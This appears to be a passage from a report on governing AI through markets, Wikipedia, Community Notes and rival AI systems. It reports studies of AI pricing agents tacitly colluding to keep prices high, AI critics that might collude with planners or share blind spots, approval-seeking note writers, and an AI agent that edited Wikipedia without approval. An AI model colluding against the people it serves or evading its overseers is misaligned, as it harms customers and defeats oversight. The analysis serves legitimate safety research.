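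When the price decides which plan the city adopts, traders can also earn more by revealing only part of what they know. Suppose the market correctly gives plan A a 60 percent chance of meeting the city's target but gives plan B 70 percent, and one trader knows that B's real chance is 55 percent. If the trader lowers B's price to 55, the city switches to A and the market refunds the bet, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader stops at 61, the city still chooses B, and the trader expects to earn $424 under Hanson's rule with b at $10,000. Anyone else who knows B's real chance has the same reason not to finish the correction, so the city adopts the worse plan.

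Refunds make sabotage cheap too. A contractor who favours A can push B's price down to 50 just before the deadline, and if the city then picks A, the contractor gets the money back. Basing the decision on average prices over several weeks would help, as averaging did for the Bitcoin contracts, because other traders would have time to respond and a failed attack would cost money.

Officials could instead treat the price as advice and make the decision themselves. Manipulating the price would then be less rewarding, because it might not change the city's decision. But traders would again have to guess what officials knew, so the difference between the two prices would be an unreliable guide to the tram's effects.

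## How Wikipedia and Community Notes govern machine suggestions

Traders correct a wrong price because they expect to profit. Wikipedia and Community Notes (the fact-checking programme on X) rely instead on unpaid volunteers, who handle a constant flow of machine suggestions. On Wikipedia, software flags edits that look harmful, and people decide whether to undo them. On Community Notes, AI systems now write many of the proposed corrections, and people decide which ones the public sees. Both systems publish most of their records, so outsiders can measure how far people follow the machines' suggestions and how easily a small group can take control.

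### The path of an edit

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and readers usually see the change at once, before any review. A program called ClueBot NG uses machine learning to undo the most obvious vandalism automatically. Other programs only flag suspicious edits for volunteers called patrollers, who check recent changes and revert, or undo, the ones they consider harmful. Anyone who disagrees can undo the revert and argue the case on the article's discussion page.

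Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can block accounts and lock pages. On the English edition, editors also elect an Arbitration Committee to settle serious conduct disputes. Bots there need permission before they edit. Their operators describe the task to a group of experienced volunteers, who usually ask for a short trial before approving it. An administrator can block any bot that malfunctions. ClueBot NG edits without a person checking each change first, but it does only the task that people approved, and they can stop it.

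Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, which share a few founding principles, such as neutrality, but mostly write and enforce their own rules. The central layer above them consists of the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the servers, and a small number of volunteers with powers across editions. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes this layer as very thin compared with a social media company's control over its site.

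### How flags steer patrollers

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) measured how much flags changed what patrollers did on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning system scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging, and a tool put a yellow, orange or red mark beside edits whose scores passed set thresholds. Edits just above and just below a threshold are almost the same in quality, but only those above it get the mark, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is very probably an effect of the mark. This method, called regression discontinuity, comes close to an experiment even though nobody assigned the marks at random.

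| Mark in TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Reverted just below threshold | Reverted just above | Implied reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow ("maybe damaging") | 5.7% | 17.3% | 0.12 |
| Orange ("likely damaging") | 25.1% | 47.4% | 0.30 |
| Red ("very likely damaging") | 72.8% | 80.3% | 0.27 |

The percentages are midpoints of the estimates for the English edition. The last column treats each mark as advice to revert. For example, an orange mark raised the revert rate by 22.3 points out of a possible 74.9, so ε is about 0.30. This figure is rough because a mark is advice to look at an edit, not necessarily to revert it. The rates also include edits seen only by people who hadn't switched the tool on, so patrollers who used it probably relied on it more than the figure suggests. At the red threshold, bots on some editions reverted edits automatically, so people may not have caused the whole increase.

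These effects are large for suggestions that anyone could ignore. Whoever sets the threshold can use them to change how many edits patrollers revert, without changing the scores or giving an order. If someone lowered the orange threshold so that another 100,000 similar edits crossed it, patrollers would revert about 22,000 more of those edits than they otherwise would.

The marks also changed whose edits patrollers reverted. Just below the yellow threshold, patrollers reverted 13.5 percent of edits by people without accounts but only 4.6 percent of edits by registered users, although the system scored both nearly the same. Just above it, the figures were 19.2 and 14.3 percent. Patrollers had apparently treated the lack of an account as a warning sign, and the marks drew their attention to registered users they would otherwise have trusted. But among registered users, a yellow mark widened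 the gap between newcomers and others, raising the revert rate from 5.6 to 18.1 percent for people without a profile page and only from 4.0 to 7.4 percent for those with one.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues found no clear sign that flags made patrollers careless. Careless reverting should have led other editors to restore more edits, but at the orange threshold, the share of reverts that a third editor undid fell slightly for edits by people without accounts, from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. The flags thus steered patrollers strongly without any visible loss of quality. However, the third editor may have seen the same flag, so this is a weak test of whether people catch the software's mistakes. The method also cannot show whether the tool led to more reverts overall or only moved patrollers' attention from unflagged edits to flagged ones.

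### Machine flags but no machine text

Wikipedia is much stricter about letting AI write. In March 2026 it barred editors from using large language models to create or edit articles, because the text they generate often breaks its core policies. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) lists two exceptions: editors may use the models to polish their own writing, without inserting generated passages, and to help with translation. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June that newer models invent facts less often but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He did think AI agents could be useful for alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

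Each Wikipedia edition sets its own rules on AI. The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar rule in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). The rule allows AI translation only if the editor knows both languages and checks the result carefully. It also permits other help, such as finding sources. Whoever publishes the text is responsible for it.

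Welcoming flags and refusing text is practical because a flag saves volunteers time by showing them where to look, whereas a chatbot can write in seconds a paragraph whose sources take an editor an hour to check. There is little evidence on how well the ban works. Editors blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without approval, and it then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI. A person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph is harder to catch. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes volunteers' evolving methods of detecting generated text and the problem of unreliable citations, but nobody can count the passages that volunteers fail to recognize.

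### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Patrollers and administrators can keep machines in check only if they are themselves accountable to other people. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued in his "iron law of oligarchy" that as organizations grow, a few early members gain a monopoly of power and their interests drift away from everyone else's. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this with the complete internal records of 683 wikis that had become large and complex. They found evidence that wikis follow Michels's law, although earlier research had suggested they might escape it. A few experienced administrators may still run a wiki well, but they have captured it if they use their position for their own ends and nobody else can remove them.

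That happened on Croatian Wikipedia. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled it and filled articles with far-right bias and disinformation. One example is its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp where Croatia's fascist government killed Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the article called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' estimates.

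Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions, to find out how the takeover happened. The Croatian edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007. One of the administrators who replaced them was for a time almost the only active "bureaucrat", who can appoint and remove administrators. Another built a personal following, coordinated with allies in private chat groups, and installed friends as administrators and two friends as "checkusers", who can see technical data that reveal whether one person operates several accounts. According to a volunteer who had handled such cases, one checkuser later fabricated data to clear himself. The group also used fake accounts to rig administrator elections.

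The administrators then used the edition's rules against their critics. One editor recalled that an administrator blocked a user for pointing out the site's far-right bias, on the grounds that this was hate speech. Another editor said that administrators repeatedly deleted edits on gay rights over small points of language or style.

Three neighbouring editions, in Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian, use closely related languages and the same software. The Bosnian edition was probably too small to be worth capturing, with about a quarter of the Croatian edition's readers. The Serbo-Croatian edition had half as many, and few of its editors cared about promoting a nation. But Serbian Wikipedia was as attractive a target as Croatian Wikipedia because it had a similar number of readers and the same kinds of disputes about national history.

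In its early days, Serbian Wikipedia made anyone who kept editing for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This spread power among people who disagreed with one another, and one editor remembered the split between liberals and right-wingers as about even. Granting powers so freely could have made the edition easier to capture, but it also developed rules for taking them away, limited the use of blocks, and required voters in administrator elections to have been active for at least three months. Editors also founded a formal organization, Wikimedia Serbia, which brought more outside scrutiny. The Croatian edition had no written policy on blocks and no procedure for removing an administrator.

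This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on a comparison of two editions and on interviews with people who already knew the outcome. The Serbian edition also had more active editors (an average of 318 a month since 2016, compared with 181 for the Croatian edition), partly because more people speak Serbian. The capture itself caused some of that gap, since the hostile atmosphere drove Croatian editors away.

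The edition recovered slowly. Editors documented the abuse in several public appeals to the wider Wikipedia community, and in 2018 the news site Balkan Insight reported on how the edition had played down Jasenovac. By 2020, largely through the efforts of volunteers, many of the administrators had lost their powers and the worst offenders could no longer edit Wikipedia at all. The Wikimedia Foundation, whose staff rarely intervene in how an edition governs itself, published an assessment in 2021. The Foundation called the case "project capture" and partly blamed the 2003 decision to create separate national editions, which had given nationalism more influence. The new administrators began to write the missing rules, but in October 2022 the policy on blocks was still a proposal.

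The damage stayed within the Croatian edition, as the fifth premise of the case for decentralization predicts. The English, German, French and Spanish editions kept describing Jasenovac accurately as a concentration and extermination camp. But the failure lasted about nine years for people who read Wikipedia in Croatian. A central publisher could have corrected the article in a day, but it could also have put the same falsehoods into every language.

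### A formula that requires disagreement

Serbian Wikipedia was fortunate to attract editors from opposing sides. Community Notes makes such opposition part of its aggregation rule. Its contributors write short notes that correct a post on X or add context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The program that combines the ratings treats each one approximately as

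rating = μ + a + h + v × s

Here μ is the average rating across the system, a is how generous the rater usually is, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. The note's score, h, measures the support that generous raters and a shared viewpoint don't explain. X shows the note to everyone if h is high enough. The program infers v from how people have rated other notes, without asking about their politics, so people who usually disagree get values with opposite signs. In practice these values closely follow the division between left and right.

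Suppose that μ is 0.2, that a is 0 for everyone, and that v is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. Ninety people on the left rate a note as helpful, and ten on the right rate it as unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but the formula fits the ratings with a slant of −0.5 and a score of 0.3, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Eighty percent of raters on each side rate a second note as helpful, and the rest rate it as unhelpful. Its average is lower, at 0.8, but it has no slant and its score is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.4, the public sees only the second note.

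*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the program also pulls every score towards zero, which matters most when a note has few ratings. If the pull counted as much as five ratings, the second note would score 0.6 × 5/(5 + 5) = 0.3 after five ratings and 0.4 after ten. In practice, notes on X need about ten ratings before the public can see them.

The formula is better at preventing bad corrections than at delivering good ones in time. A faction cannot push a note through by numbers alone. It would need allies with a long record of disagreeing with it, and faking such a record would take time and leave traces in public data. But either side can stop a note by withholding its support. According to research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never show one, and notes have typically appeared only after a post has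 received about 80 percent of its engagement. The notes that do appear are mostly good. In one review, medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and another study found that reposts dropped by 46 percent once a post had a note.

### From one bot to half of all visible notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed the arrangement X now uses, in which people and AI systems both write notes but only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025 and tells raters which notes are AI-generated. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme at SpaceXAI, explain how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

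On Wikipedia, people approve bots, but on X an AI writer has to pass an automatic test based on its last 50 notes. For example, at least 95 percent of them need working links, and another model checks whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. Ratings then determine how many notes the AI may submit each day. Its hit rate is the number of recent notes that raters found helpful, minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by its total number of recent notes. A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent may submit 500. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes on which they reached a verdict, the limit drops to two a day.

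AI accounts soon wrote a large share of Community Notes. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the most prolific contributor was a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had written 1,143 notes since the start of September. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that, at an early stage, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the notes the public saw, according to Indicator, a publication that covers deception online.

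In June 2026, a single AI writer produced 41 percent of proposed Community Notes and 52 percent of those shown publicly. Miller and colleagues' team at SpaceXAI runs this writer, using versions of the company's Grok model. Many volunteers still make the decisions, but the company that controls the aggregation rule now also writes just over half of the notes that pass it.

The company's models also filter out most posts before volunteers see any notes on them. In four weeks, 682,889 posts entered the largest feed the AI writer picks from, mostly because users had asked whether they were true. One model discarded 83 percent of them as unlikely to get a helpful note. The AI writer drafted notes for about two-thirds of the rest, and other models rejected most of those drafts. Raters received notes on 8,981 posts, or one in 76 of the original posts, and approved notes on 946.

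Volunteers can still write a note about any post, and 30 percent of posts with a visible note in June had no AI proposal. Another 42 percent had proposals only from AI. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI's note on those posts, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some may instead have stopped looking for posts to correct. If they did, a subject that one model misses could go entirely without notes. Raters from opposing sides can block a slanted note, but the formula cannot detect missing notes.

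### Whether AI notes are better

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed seven months of data ending in March 2026. The public saw 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of notes by people. This does not mean that AI notes were twice as good, because AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people write about anything, including many cryptocurrency scams.

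Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. A smaller share of the AI's notes became visible (13 percent, compared with 18 percent of the human notes), but the AI's notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI had a small advantage, with an average of 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes. When one person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71 percent of the time, the AI's note did better 16 percent of the time, and the human's did better 13 percent of the time.

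That advantage seems to come from sources and tone. Raters more often praised the AI's sources and less often called its notes argumentative. But when they found fault with a note, they marked it incorrect about as often when the AI wrote it (24 percent) as when a person did (23 percent). They were more likely to mark the AI's notes as not needed (37 percent, compared with 26 percent for people's), often because the AI had taken a joke literally.

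Ratings measure approval, and SpaceXAI trains its AI writer partly on what raters have found helpful. Like the approval-seeking adviser in Oberman's model, the writer could learn to please people without being right. The formula makes this harder because a note has to please people who usually disagree with each other, but it doesn't protect against an error that both sides believe.

### Whether human raters keep up

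AI can produce notes much faster than volunteers can judge them. In R Street's data, 72 percent of AI notes and 80 percent of human notes were still undecided. Some had divided their raters along political lines, while others had attracted too few raters. In June 2026, 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of becoming visible. The volunteer community also shrank in 2025, when the number of people who wrote at least one note in a given month fell by 8.4 percent, according to Indicator.

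R Street estimates that if every neglected AI note had received enough ratings, about 6,200 more would have become visible, roughly doubling the total. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because raters may have skipped many of those notes for good reason.

Still, 86 percent more notes reached the public each day in September 2026 than a year earlier. One reason is that AI writers use raters' time more efficiently. R Street calculates that people gave 304 ratings for each AI note that became visible and 908 for each visible human-written note. In June, notes from SpaceXAI's writer received only 22 percent of all ratings but made up 52 percent of visible notes, partly because the writer withdraws notes early. A model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts that the note will fail.

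This spares volunteers some pointless work, but for the deleted notes, a machine's prediction of how people would judge them replaces people's actual judgment. Wrong predictions are hard to detect because people stop rating a note once it is deleted. Volunteers are keeping up with AI writers only because other AI systems choose which notes deserve their attention. X could check those choices by keeping a random sample of the notes marked for deletion and seeing how many succeed.

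X is also testing Collaborative Notes, a format in which volunteers do more than accept or reject an AI's draft. As *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes, an experienced contributor flags a post, an AI drafts a note, and people rate the draft and suggest changes, which the AI can use in a new version. People can therefore ask for something that wasn't in the AI's draft, although the same AI writes every version.

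### What protects the two systems

Public records exposed most of these problems. Wikipedia keeps the history of every article, which let Croatian editors document what their administrators had done. Researchers and journalists used X's open data to work out how few accounts were writing half of the visible notes. But public records don't show what people arrange in private chat groups, and R Street could not find out who operated most of the AI accounts. The Croatian editors also found that publicity was not enough to remove anyone.

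Wikipedia's volunteers can restore an earlier version of an article at any time, so even nine years of distortion could be repaired, though this has taken a great deal of work. Raters on X can also change their verdict on a note until its status locks, which for Collaborative Notes happens after two weeks without changes. A later change does not help people who saw a false post before its note appeared.

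People unhappy with Wikipedia can copy its text and software and start again elsewhere, but readers may not follow them. The Serbo-Croatian edition became a refuge for editors tired of nationalist disputes. A Croatian editor called it "invisible" to most of Croatia's internet users, because search engines send them to the Croatian edition. X publishes the Community Notes formula and data, along with the code of SpaceXAI's note writer, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar programmes. But only X can put notes under posts on X, so contributors who leave lose the audience that made their work useful.

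X's owner has more power over Community Notes than Wikipedia's central institutions have over its editions. Those institutions gave the editions so much freedom that a captured one went uncorrected for years. X's owner could end a similar takeover overnight, but could just as quickly change the formula, the admission test or the limits on its own AI writer. Contributors would see the change if the company kept publishing its code, but they could not vote to reverse it. The owner therefore dominates them in Pettit's sense, even if it respects every rating they give.

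## Whether rival AI systems restrain one another

Community Notes relies on people who usually disagree to check one another. The fourth premise of the case for decentralization is that AI systems can do the same. People could then use advisers they do not fully trust, because a rival would expose any adviser that misled them. This protection fails if the rivals cooperate against the people they advise, or if they come to behave the same way without planning to.

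### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler's open agency depends on rival AI systems restraining one another, because people in it rely on AI critics to find the faults in AI plans. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that capable systems will not inevitably collude. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to join. It is much harder among many systems with different training and opposed goals, especially if each makes a single decision, sees little of what the others do and can spoil the scheme by reporting it.

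He thinks engineers have ordinary reasons to build the harder kind of system. Several competing proposals give better answers than one, critics catch honest mistakes as well as deception, and a fixed model that keeps no memory between tasks gives more stable results.

Suppose twenty systems review a deceptive plan. Each receives 1 unit of reward for exposing it, or S units for staying silent if all the others do too. If each of the others independently stays silent with probability 0.95, all nineteen do so only 38 percent of the time, so silence has the higher expected reward only if S is above 2.65. With one other system, an S of 1.06 would be enough.

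This calculation is less reliable when the systems are similar. Twenty copies of one model with the same information will tend to make the same choice, so the chance that all the others stay silent may be close to 95 percent instead of 38 percent. Critics can also fail together without colluding. If each of ten critics independently catches a fifth of deceptive plans, all ten miss only 11 percent of them. But if half of the deceptive plans exploit a blind spot that every critic shares, and each critic independently catches two-fifths of the rest, the ten together miss just over half, even though each still catches a fifth overall. Leading models from different companies make many of the same errors, so a panel of critics could easily have such blind spots.

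### Soares's reply

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responds to an earlier part of Drexler's programme, which divides AI into separate services. Soares argues that either the services lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough of it that the whole problem of aligning an AI with human goals reappears inside that service. He adds that unified systems would rapidly gain abilities and end the world before people and limited services could save it. He also warns that the "Imaginary Eric" he is debating may not hold the real Drexler's views.

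The first half of the dilemma does not apply to the open agency, because Drexler lets extremely capable models fill any of its roles. But the second half becomes more pressing, because if the planners and critics are all that capable and some of them have harmful goals, safety depends on the critics refusing to cooperate with the planners. Soares wants to know how to build a component that people can trust, while Drexler hopes that a system of untrusted components can be trustworthy as a whole.

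A common objection to Drexler is that systems much more intelligent than their designers would find a way to cooperate whenever they could all gain from it, even if their goals differed. Two systems that each wanted control of the same resources might prefer to take them from people first and divide them afterwards. They would not need to communicate if each could predict the other well enough.

The objection assumes that each system has goals beyond its task. A critic that examines one plan, is rewarded for finding faults and keeps no memory afterwards has nothing to gain from a scheme that succeeds next year. The two sides disagree mainly about whether training reliably produces such critics, and neither has proved its case. One can also accept Drexler's argument about large, carefully separated groups and still expect two unconstrained systems to collude as they become more capable.

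Soares's point about timing holds even if the critics never collude, because a well-behaved open agency does not stop someone else from building a dangerous agent. Drexler's answer is to use capable systems early to develop defences, with some planning attacks and others looking for ways to block them. This works only if the defenders have a big enough head start.

Somebody also has to impose Drexler's conditions. A city government could give its AI critics different data, stop them from exchanging messages and wipe their memories after each budget. In an open market, each company makes these choices, and customers often prefer an assistant that remembers them and connects to other systems. In this respect, a well-designed central system could have more internal rivalry than a market of independent firms.

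### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

Sellers who keep prices high together each have an immediate reason to undercut the others, since whoever cuts prices wins customers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models undercut each other. Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products, and each set its own price for 300 rounds. They saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, and they could leave notes for themselves for the next round. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer.

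With a production cost of 1, firms that each maximized their profit in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. The agents settled on prices well above 1.47. When they were given instructions that emphasized long-run profit, the two firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. When they were told instead that lower prices usually lead to more sales, they charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

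Fish and colleagues traced part of the cause by resetting the runs to an earlier round and replacing an agent's notes. Inserting a plan to avoid a price war raised the agent's next price by about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup, and inserting a plan to undercut lowered it by about as much. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, which is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. This resembles the example of the two petrol stations, where a price cut stops being profitable once the rival responds quickly.

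In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed long-run profit. The average price was 1.79, and average profits were a little less than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The newer model colluded less fully than GPT-4 had, but it still kept prices high.

Fish and colleagues also paired an agent that had the profit-focused instructions with one that had the instructions about lower prices. The second agent charged less and earned more. Undercutting was therefore profitable, as Drexler's argument requires, but both agents still charged more than they would have under full competition. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, the reply was that it would not, so a merchant would be unlikely to discover the problem by asking.

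### Which differences restore competition

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents to see which differences lower prices. In their theory, collusion depends partly on how patient the sellers are. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 a round while both keep prices high, 16 in a round when it undercuts the other, and 4 a round in the price war that follows. Undercutting gains 6 now and loses 6 in every later round. If profit one round away counts γ times as much as profit now, the later losses add up to 6γ/(1 − γ), so undercutting pays only when γ is below one half. One seller that impatient is enough to end the high prices. Collusion is also harder to sustain when a seller cannot see its rival's prices, because it cannot tell when to retaliate.

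The experiments used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers in Keppo and colleagues | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program that kept adapting | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
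| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in aims, information and type of algorithm weakened collusion, as Drexler would expect. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, which fell close to the competitive level only with five sellers. A market with three similar assistants of unequal ability could therefore look diverse but have little rivalry.

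The information agents see can matter as much as which model they use. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs eventually drove prices down almost to cost, although some needed millions of rounds. Language models that read the full record of their rival's prices before setting a new price each round kept prices high. Models that worked from a summary and chose a range of prices to draw on for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other.

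Mixed markets were less predictable. In some, one agent repeatedly returned to a high price while the other stayed just below it, and both earned more than they would have under full competition. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority cannot judge a pricing agent from its instructions and underlying model alone.

This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that designers can make collusion harder by limiting what systems observe and when they act. It gives less reason to expect markets to use those limits, because a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to choose limits that lower them. Fish and colleagues also note that a memory like the notes in their experiment has since become a standard part of language-model agents. The AI critics Drexler proposes would have no memory.

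### Paying systems to inform on one another

None of the pricing agents were rewarded for exposing a rival, so these experiments did not test the most important part of Drexler's design. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes adding such rewards. An agent that reported suspicious behaviour, such as bidders taking turns to win, would receive a bounty if a person or an automated overseer confirmed the report. Separate "shadow agents" could watch prices and messages without trading, and be rewarded only for detecting collusion. Even imperfect reporting could deter collusion by creating a moderate risk of discovery.

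Someone has to confirm the violations that AI critics report. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 plans are deceptive, and that a critic flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the honest ones. It will produce 90 correct reports and 495 false ones, so the overseer must examine 585 plans to find 90 deceptive ones. If people can't tell which reports are right, they may pay for persuasive accusations instead of accurate ones. If another AI system decides, it needs a critic of its own. A bounty for reports also gives two agents a reason to stage a violation and split the reward whenever it exceeds the penalty.

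A pilot could measure these design problems. Researchers could plant known faults in plans, vary the bounty, and count how many faults the critics report when the planner runs on the same model as the critics and when it runs on a different one.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Rival AI systems can also stop being independent even when they gain nothing from deception. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five turns, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

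Every group settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many turns as there are agents. Some letters won much more often than others, even when the agents showed no initial preference. This bias came from how agents responded to mixed experiences. In a version with the letters Q and M, an agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent in the same position chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Small asymmetries like this one led the whole group to settle on M.

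A test of a single agent would have missed the bias. The result also differs from Condorcet's jury, in which adding independent members makes a mistake less likely. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) used the measured tendencies of four models to simulate much larger groups. As groups grew, chance mattered less, and above a certain size every group that agreed chose the same word. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favoured word won 63 percent of the time in the smallest groups compared and every time in the largest. Interaction sometimes reversed the agents' initial preference.

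Choosing between the words "her" and "his", two of the four models settled on one and two on the other, although their individual preferences had been nearly the same. Mixing models may not be a remedy, because *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that a mixed population converged on the view of its strongest member when the question had no correct answer. It also cites work in which teams of different models beat their best member on problems where good reasoning is easy to recognize. Mixing models may therefore help most with questions that people could check anyway, and least with matters of taste or value, such as how much a city should spend on parks.

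Conventions can also be easy to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues let a group of agents settle on one letter, then added agents that always played another. With one model, a single such agent converted the rest of a group of 48. With another, the added agents had to make up 67 percent of the group. Experiments with people have put the threshold at around 25 percent. Whoever controls a few persistent agents could therefore have great influence or almost none, and nobody could tell which without testing that model on that question.

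### From the laboratory to deployed systems

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes the fair criticism that the naming game rewards matching, so conventions are to be expected. The more informative findings are which convention wins and how group size affects it. In the city, an adviser is not rewarded directly for recommending the same budget as its neighbours' advisers, but it might be rewarded indirectly if residents prefer an adviser whose figures resemble those of their friends.

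A larger replication shows how much the results depend on details. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open models through five classic experiments. Ten formed conventions in the naming game. Of the nine he then tested with committed minorities, seven gave way to minorities of 20 to 40 percent, and the other two held out even against 40 percent. None gave way to a minority nearly as small as the single agent in 48 from the earlier study.

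Trivial changes had large effects. One model formed conventions in 90 percent of runs when its character description was written as a sentence and in none when it was written as a table. In a different game, swapping the order of two options cut another model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf judges that such experiments can support little more than exploratory claims, and that the formation of conventions is their most robust result.

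These games can show that a failure is possible and which conditions encourage it, but not how often it happens in business. Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data because companies have only recently started using language models to set prices. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster, but either weaker competition or better demand forecasts could explain this.

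Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month and found that they adopted the customs of each community and objected when others broke them. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts moved further from the characters they had declared. The agents did restrain one another, but they pushed each other toward conformity. An AI adviser that objects to unusual behaviour might catch a corrupt rival, but it might also discourage the only one that has noticed a mistake the others share.

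Groups increasingly include both people and AI agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that adding AI members changed how strongly groups agreed, whose expressions shaped the agreement and what the agreed terms meant. A group's agreement can therefore seem sound even when some human members contributed less to it.

### How competition turns advisers into agents

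Rivalry also affects the people and firms that use AI, and it can weaken human control even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. At first, a person usually checks the AI's advice before acting on it. As the advice proves reliable, checking rarely changes anything and takes up a larger share of the time the task still requires, so the person starts to approve suggestions in batches. The person then lets the system act within limits without approving each action, as when landlords let RealPage's software apply rent changes automatically. If nothing goes visibly wrong, the person widens the limits.

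Competition makes it costly for a firm to pause for human review. Suppose a firm's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which ten are wrong, and each error costs the firm 50 euros and outsiders 200. If staff spend two minutes reviewing each decision, the work takes about 33 hours a day and costs 1,000 euros at 30 euros an hour. If this review catches half the errors, it saves the firm 250 euros and outsiders 1,000. Society gains from the review, but the firm loses 750 euros a day. A rival that drops the review can charge less, and a firm that keeps it may eventually have to drop it too or close.

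Every firm's managers might prefer that all firms keep their reviewers, but no firm can bring that about alone, just as no driver could avoid the shortcut's delays by changing routes. The harm can also be hard to see because it falls on people who never dealt with the firm.

Later steps make the change harder to reverse. Reviewers leave or lose practice, and nobody trains replacements. Suppliers and customers adopt their own agents and come to expect answers in seconds. A firm that brought people back would then be slower than its rivals and would have to rebuild its skills. This is the economic part of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It contributes to the political part, because a legislature that depends on automated firms for revenue is less likely to require them to keep human reviewers.

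Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a related process, which they call the erosion of control, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In both accounts, people can lose control without any AI system seeking power. Each transfer of authority can make sense for the person who makes it, and the system that receives it can obey throughout.

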